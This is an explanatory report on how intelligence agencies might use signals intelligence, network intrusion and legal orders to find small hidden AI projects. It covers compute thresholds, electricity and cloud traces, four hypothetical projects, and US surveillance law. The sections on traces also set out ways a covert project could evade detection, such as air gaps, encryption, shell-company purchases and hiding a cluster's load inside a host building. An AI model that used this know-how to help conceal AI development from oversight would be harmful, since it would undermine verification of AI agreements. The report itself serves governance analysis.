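# Signals and cyber intelligence collection against small AI development efforts

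## What a hidden AI project is and how agencies would look for it

A hidden AI project is a group that develops artificial intelligence and tries to keep one or more governments from finding out. Intelligence agencies have long looked for secret weapons programmes by listening to communications, breaking into computers and demanding records from companies, and they can use the same methods on this newer target. A large project's buildings and electricity use will probably reveal it. A small project, meaning one with at most a few hundred AI chips, lacks these signs, so agencies have to rely much more on what its members send, store and buy.

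Developing a modern AI model mostly means training it. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them step by step until the model does well on its data. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. One operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total number of FLOPs measures how much computing a training run used. Training DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The work runs on AI chips, processors that do many such operations at once. The usual standard for comparison is Nvidia's H100, which can perform 990 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. An "H100-equivalent" is any computing capacity equal to that. Post-training, which alters an existing model, has usually taken far less computing than pre-training, which builds one from nothing.

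### Three ways to collect

Signals intelligence is intelligence that an agency gets by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. The agency copies traffic as it passes through a cable, a radio link or a company's equipment, and picks out a target's messages with a selector, which is an identifier such as an email address or phone number. It sometimes gets the content of the messages, but often gets only metadata, such as who communicated, when, from where and how much.

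Network exploitation means secretly entering computers or networks to copy information from them. Compelled disclosure means using a legal order to make a company hand over data it holds or can access.

Suppose a researcher rents chips from a cloud company to test an idea, then emails the results to a colleague. Interception could catch the email. Network exploitation could copy the training code, logs and unsent drafts from the researcher's laptop. An order to the cloud company could produce the invoice, the login times and perhaps the stored files. But end-to-end encryption, whose keys only the communicating parties hold, limits an interceptor to metadata. An air gap, the deliberate isolation of a computer from outside networks, keeps out remote intruders. And a project that runs everything on-premises, on its own machines in its own rooms, creates no cloud records for an order to obtain.

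These methods work much better once an agency has the name of a target. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists gathering intelligence on known high-risk targets and identifying unknown ones as separate tasks, and models the second on past searches for covert weapons programmes. AI research looks harder to find than those programmes were, because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are data centres and chips, and it needs relatively few chips.

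### Why size matters

Outsiders can estimate the size of the largest sites without secret sources. *Google Omaha*, a page the research group Epoch AI updated in September 2026, uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, regulatory filings and chip data to put one Google data centre in Nebraska at about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how the visible signs of a computing site diminish as it gets smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look odd on a building of some 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. With 100, the whole installation fits inside a 12-metre container and uses the kind of packaged air conditioning found in 43% of US commercial buildings.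 Its 100-kilowatt load also would not stand out in a utility's records, since millions of mid-sized commercial customers have similar loads.

The evidence for the 10,000 threshold is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten admit. It comes from a single open study of satellite images, whose software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. An agency with better sensors may do better, but it seems very unlikely to do a hundred times better.

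Counting chips is of limited use for finding a small project. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Ordinary businesses surely own many of the other 4.5 million, but a few hundred chips would go unnoticed among them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, still prefer tracking chips through their narrow supply chain to "hoping to detect secret data centers". That is sensible for chips that factories have yet to ship, but someone would have to find the chips already in private hands.

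Koopmanschap and Barten suspect that signals intelligence, like satellite imagery, works less well against smaller sites, though they do not analyse this in detail. A smaller site does employ fewer people, who leave fewer traces. But how much a group communicates depends on how many people it has and how they work, and only loosely on how many chips it owns. Ten careless people with fifty chips could be easier to find through their messages than three careful people with five hundred.

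### What a small project could achieve

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best evidence that small projects matter. Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. For each one, Barnett added up the computing used in the original paper's experiments and noted the hardware. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. Scher, who cites the finding, gives the equivalent in total operations as roughly 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s running at half their 16-bit speed can complete in three days. Even the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, came out of experiments on one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100.

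Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable", but this means only that Scher knows of no mechanism that could reliably find *all* such clusters in the world. Scher leaves a proper analysis to others. An agency has an easier task if it wants to find one project run by people it already has some reason to suspect.

Barnett's count has weaknesses that could make it too low or too high. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and often the later work that confirms an idea at scale, so the innovations took more hardware than the count shows. But researchers with few chips would economise. The hardware used for a typical innovation has also roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the median new idea in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s, more than a small project has.

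Another objection concerns scale. Scher notes that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments do poorly in large ones, so anyone who wants to push the frontier must eventually test on more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines a related question, how much the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much more computing the models then needed. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimate that others from the literature explain less than another tenfold. They attribute most of the rest to changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computing,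 above all the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one. These models were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters, and the figures for larger scales are extrapolations.

This makes it harder for a small project to benefit from its discoveries using only its own hardware, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the project can make them. The transformer is Gundlach and colleagues' main example of a gain that needs scale, yet Barnett lists it among ideas that needed very little hardware to find. A hidden group might well discover something valuable and then have to seek a large cluster, or a partner who has one. Scher argues that the group becomes easier to detect at that point.

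Even the finding about scale may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that the field may have developed methods suited to large scales because it kept adding computing power. People who had only small clusters might look for different methods and find some that work at that scale.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects that large language models will never reach human-level general intelligence, but that another kind of AI, closer to the brain, will. Byrnes believes the human cortex is a more or less uniform learning algorithm, simple enough for a small genome to specify, which would mean that an algorithm this powerful exists and nobody has found it yet. Byrnes guesses that once somebody does, a single consumer gaming chip could be enough for human-level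 AI, "even for training from scratch", and tens of thousands of actors would be able to train a superintelligence.

Part of the reasoning is in an earlier post by Byrnes, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). About 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals cross the brain's synapses each second. If one operation can stand in for each signal, the brain does at most 10¹⁴ operations a second, about a tenth of what an H100 can do. From this and a look at memory, Byrnes gave 75% odds that one gaming PC of 2023 could *run* a human-level AI. The estimate for training is weaker, since *Foom & Doom 1* offers it as a guess and does not defend it. The brain shows that an efficient algorithm is possible, but that doesn't mean anyone is close to writing it down. Byrnes also estimates that more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on the path to superintelligence.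 Still, someone planning a search should keep the possibility in mind, because if Byrnes is right, chips would no longer be a useful clue. The remaining clue would be the researchers, who for now mostly publish their toy models openly.

### A proposed ban and who might break it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty on what governments might forbid and how they might police it. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as does Barnett, so the case for worrying about small clusters comes largely from people who want AI development halted.

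Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. For models that predate the agreement, it bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be kept in a declared facility and monitored. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to a well-funded university lab's.

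At half of their 8-bit speed, 16 H100s, the most allowed in an unmonitored cluster, do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach the monitoring threshold for training in 7.3 days and the post-training limit in a little over ten weeks. Reaching the outright ban on training would take two years, which Scher and colleagues consider somewhat impractical for a violator. Someone with such a cluster could therefore make forbidden changes to an existing open model much faster than they could build a forbidden new one.

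Limits on chips and training would become less effective if algorithms kept improving, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover methods that would greatly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI or cut the computing it needs, training spread across multiple sites, and better AI chips or ways of making them. Scher and colleagues concede that hiding such research might take only a few people and common hardware. They think sites with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and sites with 10,000 relatively easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

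National intelligence agencies would do much of the searching. The draft counts cyber and signals capabilities among "national technical means", the arms-control term for a state's own tools of verification. The parties promise not to interfere with each other's tools or deliberately hide things from them. A central technical body receives what the agencies pass on. The draft does not require states to spy, on the assumption that they will want to anyway. Credible information can lead to a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours, but the United States and China, at first the only members of the governing council, must both agree to it. An agency's evidence would therefore have to convince a rival government, which may require revealing something about how the agency got it. As a last resort, the draft allows cyber or military action against a project, though whether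 the threat of sabotage deters anyone is disputed.

The agreement is only a proposal, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for it does not exist yet. The proposals give only indirect evidence on whether any country already forbids small AI projects as such. Scher writes that certain research "would become illegal" under the agreement, which suggests that it is generally legal now but does not show whether it is legal in any particular country. A project can also break laws unrelated to its size or aims, such as the US export controls on AI chips. An agency that began a search today would have a stronger legal basis if it used a power that does not require AI research to be a crime, such as Section 702, the US provision for collecting foreigners' communications through American companies.

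Scher describes three kinds of violator. The first is a state running a covert project that verifiers may not even suspect, with excellent security and perhaps secret data centres. The second is an established AI developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is highly capable, well known and generally law-abiding. The third is a rogue academic or poorly funded researcher, perhaps with ideological motives, who will make progress slowly or through a new paradigm, if at all. The rogue researcher is the obvious candidate for a small project, but a state could also keep a team small on purpose, and a company could hide forbidden experiments on a few dozen chips among its legitimate work. An agency investigating a company knows from the start where to send an order. A rogue researcher probably depends on ordinary commercial services, which hold plenty of records, but the agency first has to learn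 whose records to ask for.

The number of possible suspects therefore matters. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI, and an agency could plausibly work through a list of that length. But the list may not stay useful, because Scher expects AI systems to take over much of the research within several years. A project could then manage with chips and hardly any people, leaving few members who might inform on it or whose communications an agency could intercept.

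## What traces a small AI project leaves

Even a project with little outside communication needs people, chips, data and usually an existing model to build on. These mostly come from outsiders, who keep records. Two projects with identical hardware can therefore leave very different traces, depending on how much each gets from others.

### Four hypothetical projects

These four projects are invented. Each has 64 H100s, enough to fill eight standard servers. That is four times as many chips as the draft agreement would allow outside a monitored facility.

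1. The start-up: twelve people in a country that is neither the United States nor China, none of them American, rent their chips from a US cloud company. They use American services for email, code and AI assistance and take no special care to hide.
2. The Chinese group: eight people in China, with no state backing, rent from a Chinese cloud company and organise their work over Chinese messaging apps. Because of US export controls, the cloud may supply the same capacity on other chips.
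3. The five Americans: five US citizens own their servers and run them in a rented commercial unit in the United States. They use end-to-end encrypted messages and no cloud.
4. The state laboratory: a foreign government employs twenty researchers in a guarded building. Their chips sit behind an air gap, and staff carry files in and out on disks.

Chips spend part of any training run waiting for data or for each other, so they run below full speed. If these 64 chips average 40% of their full 16-bit speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, together they do 64 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. In 30 days that comes to about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP.

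| Total computing | What it corresponds to | Time on 64 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | Enough for about half of the innovations Barnett catalogued | 11 hours |
| 10²² FLOP | Draft agreement: monitoring of new training begins | 4.5 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Draft agreement: limit on post-training of older models | 45 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft agreement: ban on new training | 15 months |
| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Training DeepSeek-V3 | 3.7 years |

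Using 8-bit arithmetic would halve the times, because an H100 does it twice as fast. Either way, all four projects could exceed the draft agreement's monitoring threshold within a week and its post-training limit in a month or two.

Other proposals are much more permissive. Among those Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the next strictest limit on computing speed is 10¹⁷ operations a second, and exceeding it only triggers regulation. At full 16-bit speed, 64 H100s reach 6.4 × 10¹⁶. On size alone, all four projects would be legal and unsupervised under those proposals.

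### How conspicuous the electricity is

Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts a chip, so 64 chips draw about 83 kilowatts at that rating. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) assumes the servers run somewhat below their rating, adds cooling, and estimates a load of roughly 100 kilowatts at the electricity meter, compared with an average of 1.2 kilowatts for an American household.

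The five Americans therefore can't work from a garage, but in a commercial unit their power use would be high without being extraordinary. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, and about 492,000 average 50 or more, according to a model of the national building stock. That is fewer than the "millions" of comparable customers Koopmanschap and Barten assume, but still far too many to visit.

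The shape of the load is a better clue. A typical business averages about half its peak demand because it closes at night, while a training cluster runs at nearly the same level day and night. Parshall looked for buildings above 50 kilowatts whose average load in a typical month exceeded 90% of the peak, and found six among 796 measured buildings and seven or eight among the 492,000 modeled ones. The measured buildings are a convenience sample, so these figures may miss cold stores and telephone exchanges with similarly flat loads. Still, a utility that searched for flat loads would probably find only a few candidates.

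This works best against a cluster that is always busy. People who are testing ideas leave chips idle while they fix bugs or sleep, so their load looks more like an ordinary business's. The five Americans could also put their servers inside a larger company. Parshall assumes that nobody notices a load below a fifth of the host's own, so they would need a host that averages about half a megawatt. Random inspections would then be of little use, because inspectors who wanted a 95% chance of finding the single site would have to visit 95% of the possible hosts. Parshall's more encouraging estimate, fewer than 3,000 visits a year, is for a run spread over some 130 sites, where finding any one of them is enough.

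Utilities look for hidden loads. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers averaging more than 3.8 kilowatts, less than a twentieth of what 64 chips use. But an agency looking for the state laboratory can't expect the local utility to help, so it would have to get the grid data by espionage. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions this possibility, but the data wouldn't reveal the laboratory if it ran on its own generator. Electricity use wouldn't reveal the start-up or the Chinese group either, because their 64 chips sit among thousands of others in a cloud company's data centre.

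### Recruiting and working together

To hire someone, a group has to approach them and later pay them. The approach leaves messages with email and networking companies, and the salary leaves records with banks and tax offices. Scher briefly suggests using financial intelligence to look for hiring.

Scher and colleagues estimated how many people an agency would have to watch. They added up the contributors listed for six leading models and got 2,708. After allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimated that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions, perhaps tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

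The draft agreement provides for monitoring where researchers on restricted topics go to work next. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 kept former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs. A researcher who leaves a well-known AI company, stops publishing and names no new employer is worth checking. But this method only finds people an agency already watches. The five Americans might be competent engineers who never worked at a leading company, and a state can recruit graduates before they have published anything.

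Once the members have found each other, they have to coordinate. The start-up's twelve people produce emails, calendars and shared documents all day, and the companies that host these hold both the content and the metadata. The Chinese group leaves similar records with Chinese companies. Five people who work in one room need to send each other almost nothing, and encryption hides most of what they do send.

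Wasil and colleagues list staying small as a way for an organisation to avoid whistleblowers, but outsiders can still notice a small project. Parshall estimates that 16 chips need about one hands-on repair a year, so 64 would need about four. The five Americans might do these repairs themselves, but they would probably still need an electrician, an internet provider and a landlord, any of whom may wonder about the servers.

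Some projects will reveal themselves. Scher notes that people who object to a ban might publish their results or hold events. The International Atomic Energy Agency already reads the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and an agency could do the same with AI papers at little cost. This would find projects that publish in defiance of a ban but miss those careful enough to keep their work secret.

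### Getting chips

A group that rents chips needs an account with a cloud company, which will have a name, payment and contact details, and an hourly log of use. Running 64 chips for 30 days takes 46,080 chip-hours. At an illustrative $2 each, that is about $92,000 a month, and the customer's bank also sees the payments. A start-up can rent through a reseller or a shell company, but then the reseller knows the customer, and the cloud company still knows how the chips were used.

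Buying 64 H100s, which would have cost around $2 million at 2025 prices, would also have left records with the seller, the shipper, the bank and often a customs office. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and that governments compare the reports with customs data. They also list ways around these checks, including shell companies, older chips and chips made locally.

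The paper's main example of financial intelligence is a bank's report that helped expose a bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. Two million dollars is a much smaller sum to detect. A software company could spend it on servers without anyone asking why, although five private individuals might have to explain the spending to their bank.

A purchase also creates records only once, while renting creates new ones every hour. If the five Americans bought their servers two years before anybody became interested in them, an investigator has to rely on the seller having kept the paperwork. The purchase may be an investigator's best opportunity to detect the state laboratory, because its chips had to come from outside the air gap. But its government could have bought them through a front company, or taken them from a legitimate national computing centre, which would leave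 no new transaction to find.

### Getting data and a model

Downloading public training data leaves fairly weak traces. The site that hosts a dataset can record who downloaded it, and the internet provider can see a large transfer, but students and companies download the same files every day. Data that a group buys, or pays people to write, is more revealing because it involves a contract and usually some correspondence about what the data should contain.

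AI models used to be more useful to an investigator. The strongest have mostly been closed, so their owners keep the parameters and customers send requests to the owners' computers. If the start-up uses such a model to write and debug its training code, the AI company has records of the account, the payments and, for as long as it keeps them, the requests. Those requests may describe the project better than any email between its members. If the start-up also collects the model's answers in bulk to train its own model, the volume might alert the company.

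Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and a group with enough chips can then run it without further contact with the company that made it. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese company Moonshot first offered that model only through its own service, on 23 October, and promised the parameters by 4 November. Until the parameters were released, users had to send their requests to Moonshot, either directly or through another company. After the release, they needed to download the model only once.

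A project that uses an open model for this privacy gets a somewhat weaker model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a composite of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its parameters were released, and it will keep growing until a better open model appears.

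The gap is larger on other measures. Epoch AI finds that it has averaged four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison on 17 benchmarks, estimates a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public test data and eight to ten months on those with private data. Public tests may therefore overstate how well open models perform, perhaps because the questions end up in training data. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

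Most hidden projects lose little by accepting a delay of this size. They would have lost much more a few years ago, when Meta's open Llama 2 scored 39.9 on a composite of four tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A group that avoided AI companies then had to use a far worse model. Today a group that wants to remove safeguards from a capable model, or to have AI help with its research, can start from an open one. Only a group that needs the best available model still has a strong reason to deal with the model's owner.

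Sixty-four chips are enough to run a model of this class. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 2,800 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 64 have 5,120. The 16 chips that the draft agreement would leave unmonitored have only 1,280, which is too few even at half a byte per parameter. Retraining all of Kimi K3 would take several times the memory of running it, so a project with 64 chips would have to train only a small set of added parameters or choose a smaller model.

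The download itself still leaves a trace. At a gigabit a second, 2,800 gigabytes take more than six hours, and both the hosting site and the internet provider can log the transfer. The download is a better clue than most because few people without a rack of servers have any use for a model this large, while plenty download small open models out of curiosity. The five Americans could avoid the download by getting a copy on disks from a friend, and the state laboratory has to bring its copy in on disks anyway.

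As AI takes over research work, researchers may ask a model questions they once emailed to colleagues. If the model is commercial, the AI company holds the record instead of the email company, but if the group runs an open model itself, no outsider has a record.

### Experimenting and training

Research code changes many times a day. Most groups keep it in a repository, which records each change with its author and time, and many pay a company to host it. A repository's history may be more useful to an analyst than the group's messages about the code, because it includes the ideas that failed. The start-up's repository is on an American company's servers. But an engineer can set up a private repository in an afternoon, and outsiders can then read it only through an intrusion, an informant or a warrant.

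A group can't easily do without such records. Scher points out that research is difficult and that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments. Even the state laboratory probably has detailed logs of its work, though they are stored somewhere very hard to reach.

People who rent chips also have to log in to them remotely. Encryption hides what they type, but internet companies along the route can record which addresses connected, when, and how much data they exchanged. The draft agreement anticipates a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The payroll, logins and usage logs of such a project would fall under three legal systems, which would slow an investigator down but also give three governments a chance to notice the project. The five Americans can work next to their servers. If one of them connects from home at weekends,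 the home internet provider carries a regular encrypted link to a commercial unit, as it does for many people who work from home.

Training, the part that treaties mostly regulate, produces little network traffic outside the site. The chips exchange enormous amounts of data, but over cables inside the room. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the outside traffic as an occasional dataset download, software update or upload of a saved copy of the model. They consider this a weak signal that an air gap removes completely. A run spread over several sites would have to send its training updates across public networks, but a project with 64 chips doesn't need several sites.

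Training leaves a regular pulse in the electricity supply, because chips draw less power during parts of each training step. Parshall added recordings of real training jobs, with steps of 10 to 16 seconds, to recordings from real power networks. When a 16-chip cluster drew its power from one of the supply's three phases, software detected the pulse at a building's main meter in every hour tested. When the cluster drew evenly from all three, other loads soon hid the pulse further up the network. None of the training recordings came from the pre-training of a language model.

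This might help confirm a suspicion about a particular building, but it can't yet locate an unknown one, because just one false alarm a day on each of the 200,000 local power lines in the United States would add up to six million a month.

The start-up and the Chinese group have less privacy at this stage. Their cloud companies can see 64 chips running steadily for weeks, which suggests training even to someone who can't read the code. Many legitimate customers do the same, so the pattern is of little use to an agency until it has another reason to look at the account.

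### Running the result

A finished model that only its makers use can leave as few traces as its training did. But a model with customers needs a website, user accounts and a way to take payments, each of which usually involves another company. People will also talk about a product that is unexpectedly good. Scher proposes testing models for abilities that their developers' declared work can't explain, but this requires access to the model, so it can't expose an entirely secret project.

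A successful group may want to repeat its work at a larger scale. If inspectors monitored the large clusters, Scher would have them review the code of every substantial training run for unfamiliar methods. That would be a serious obstacle for the five Americans, who could spend two years leaving almost no records and then have to open an account with a cloud company and show it, or its inspectors, what they had been hiding. The state laboratory might avoid this if its government has its own large cluster that nobody else inspects.

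## What United States law lets agencies collect

No US law gives intelligence agencies a general power to look for AI projects. They have several powers to collect communications and records, each with its own rules about whom they may target and why. If none of these powers covers a project, agencies cannot lawfully collect its communications or records, even if it leaves many traces. Whether a power applies depends on the answers to four questions.

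An agency first has to establish whether the target is a US person. Citizens, permanent residents and companies incorporated in the United States all qualify. An unincorporated group also qualifies if "a substantial number" of its members are citizens or permanent residents, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies. An American engineer in Singapore is a US person, but a Brazilian student visiting Boston is not. If a foreign start-up incorporates in Delaware, the company becomes a US person, but its foreign staff do not.

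The next question is location, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) protects everyone inside the United States, including foreigners, much more than it protects foreigners abroad. The agency then asks whether it needs an American company's help. It needs a statute to force a company to hand over data, but it may not need a court if it can copy the same messages from a cable abroad. The last question is the purpose of the collection. An agency can use intelligence powers only to obtain foreign intelligence, and investigators can get a criminal warrant only if there is a crime.

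### Section 702: foreigners who use American services

Section 702 came out of a dispute over how closely judges should supervise surveillance. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration intercepted international communications without asking the FISA Court, the secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance inside the United States. When the programme became public in 2005, the administration sought the court's approval. In January 2007 the court let the government decide who was linked to Al Qaeda, but in May the court began making that decision itself for each target. The administration complained about the resources this took. Congress responded with a temporary law that August and with Section 702 in July 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

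Section 702 lets agencies choose their own targets under rules that the court approves. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit certifications naming the kinds of intelligence the government wants, along with procedures for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching the results. If the court approves, the government can issue directives that require companies that carry or store communications to help.

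A target must be a foreigner who reasonably seems to be abroad and is likely to have or communicate intelligence of a kind that an approved certification covers. An analyst records the supporting facts for every selector. The court doesn't approve individual targets, but Justice Department lawyers later review each one the National Security Agency (NSA) chooses. The target must also meet a need in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, through which the president and senior advisers tell agencies what to work on. A senior official would have to add hidden AI projects to the framework before analysts could pursue them.

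ODNI estimates that Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, 20% more than the year before. The start-up's twelve members would hardly add to the workload, but the agency would need their email addresses or phone numbers first. Section 702 doesn't permit bulk collection, and Congress has banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target. An agency therefore can't use Section 702 to search all of a cloud company's customers for ones who seem to be training a model. It is better suited to finding the other members of a project once one is known.

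### Title I: foreign powers and their agents

Title I of FISA covers electronic surveillance inside the United States. The government needs a separate court order for every target. A judge grants one only if there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using, or about to use, the account or place to be monitored. Title III sets a similar test for physical searches.

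The definition of a foreign power is a closed list that includes foreign governments, entities they direct and control, foreign political organisations, and groups engaged in international terrorism or the international proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. A private company that develops AI is not on the list. An agent of a foreign power is, roughly, someone who acts for one. To treat a US person as an agent, the government generally also has to show that the person was knowingly involved in something like spying, sabotage or terrorism.

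ODNI counts 278 orders in 2025 under Title I and the other provisions that require probable cause. They covered an estimated 606 targets, 49 of them US persons. The court sometimes refuses applications, as it did in January 2025 when the FBI asked to use a surveillance technique that is still classified. The FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using "each of the facilities" it wanted to watch. The same reasoning would probably defeat a request to watch many accounts to find the few that belong to a hidden project.

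Under a narrow exception, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance for up to a year without a court order if it covers only channels that foreign powers alone use, or technical signals from property that a foreign power openly and exclusively controls. Agencies could use this exception to monitor an embassy, but not a start-up.

### Executive Order 12333: collection abroad

American agencies do much of their collection outside the country under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. Its definition of foreign intelligence includes the activities of "foreign persons", so a target need not work for a government. An agency can use the order to tap a cable abroad or break into a foreign computer, and no court approves the targets. But an executive order can't force an American company to hand over its customers' messages, and FISA still governs electronic surveillance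 inside the United States.

A later order, 14086, has limited signals intelligence since 2022 to protect people of all nationalities. Agencies may collect only for the objectives it lists. One is understanding foreign organisations that pose a current or potential threat to US national security, which could plausibly include a group building dangerous AI.

Sections 703 and 704 of FISA required an agency to get a court order, based on probable cause, before targeting Americans abroad. Both sections lapsed with Section 702 in June 2026. A Section 704 order lasts at most 90 days, so any order issued before the lapse had expired by about 10 September. That appears to leave Americans abroad, including any who work for the start-up, with the protection of Executive Order 12333's own rule. The rule still requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, but the Attorney General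 makes that finding instead of a judge.

### The criminal warrant

A judge can issue a search warrant if investigators show probable cause that a particular place or account contains evidence of a crime. An order to intercept live communications has stricter requirements. The crime must be on a statutory list, and ordinary methods must have failed or look unlikely to work. The order lasts at most 30 days unless the judge extends it. The target can be of any nationality and doesn't need to have a connection to a foreign government.

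American law separates domestic investigations from foreign intelligence for historical reasons. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups even when it cites national security, but the court did not decide what rule should apply to foreign powers. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry, then found that the executive branch had long watched domestic groups because of their political views, and Congress passed FISA partly in response. An agency that monitored Americans only because their research seemed dangerous would be asking courts to weaken a protection that dates from those abuses.

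### Whether an AI project counts as foreign intelligence

FISA's definition of "foreign intelligence information" has two parts. The narrower one lists particular threats from foreign powers and their agents, such as attack, sabotage, terrorism and "the international proliferation of weapons of mass destruction". An AI model is not such a weapon, since FISA limits the term to certain explosive, incendiary, chemical, biological and radiological weapons. A project that used AI to design a pathogen might qualify because of the pathogen. The attack and sabotage categories would apply only if somebody meant to use the AI for those purposes and was acting as, or for, a foreign power.

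The broader part of the definition covers "information with respect to a foreign power or foreign territory that relates to" national defence, national security or foreign affairs. Information about a US person must be *necessary* to those ends, not just related to them. If a government believes that superintelligence could be catastrophic, a secret attempt to build it in another country clearly relates to national security. It is less clear whether information about a private company is "with respect to" foreign territory. On a loose reading, the phrase covers anything that happens in a foreign country. A stricter reading limits it to the affairs of the territory itself, such as its politics or armed forces, and would exclude a start-up that rents an office there. The loose reading seems more natural, but it would make nearly any foreign business with some bearing on security a possible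 subject of intelligence collection.

Even under the loose reading, Section 702 also requires the information to fall within a certification. ODNI lists four subjects that the court has approved so far: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drugs. The state laboratory falls under foreign governments. A private AI project doesn't obviously fall under any of the four unless the agency can connect it to a government or a weapon.

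### Drugs as a precedent

Congress could add AI to the definition as it added drugs in April 2024. International trafficking arguably already fell under the broader part of the definition, but the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act extended the narrower part to cover "international production, distribution, or financing" of illicit synthetic drugs, opioids, cocaine and other drugs that drive overdose deaths, along with their precursors. Unlike the clauses on terrorism and weapons, the drug clause doesn't mention a foreign power, so intelligence about a purely private trafficker qualifies. An AI clause worded the same way would cover the start-up.

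The government then applied for a separate drug certification. According to ODNI, the FISA Court appointed outside advisers to assess how the government's reading of the law on drugs would affect its other Section 702 collection. On 20 February 2025 the court refused the certification. It found the application generally lawful but wanted the NSA's and CIA's procedures to state explicitly the stricter standard for information about US persons. The government made the change, and the court approved the certification on 9 April, almost a year after Congress changed the definition.

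An agency should therefore expect some delay between a new AI law and the first collection under it. The law would also be harder to draft than the drug clause, which covers illicit products, because nearly all AI development is legal. A clause about "advanced AI" in general would make ordinary foreign software companies eligible targets. A computing threshold would narrow it, but analysts would then need some evidence of how much computing a project uses before they could target the people whose messages might contain that evidence.

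### How Section 702 lapsed

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date. The 2024 act set it at 20 April 2026, and Congress then extended it by ten days. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with heavier criminal penalties for abuse and a new requirement that the FBI provide written statements about searches, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The Senate declined to take it up. Both chambers agreed the next day to a second short extension, to 12 June (The Washington Times, 2026).

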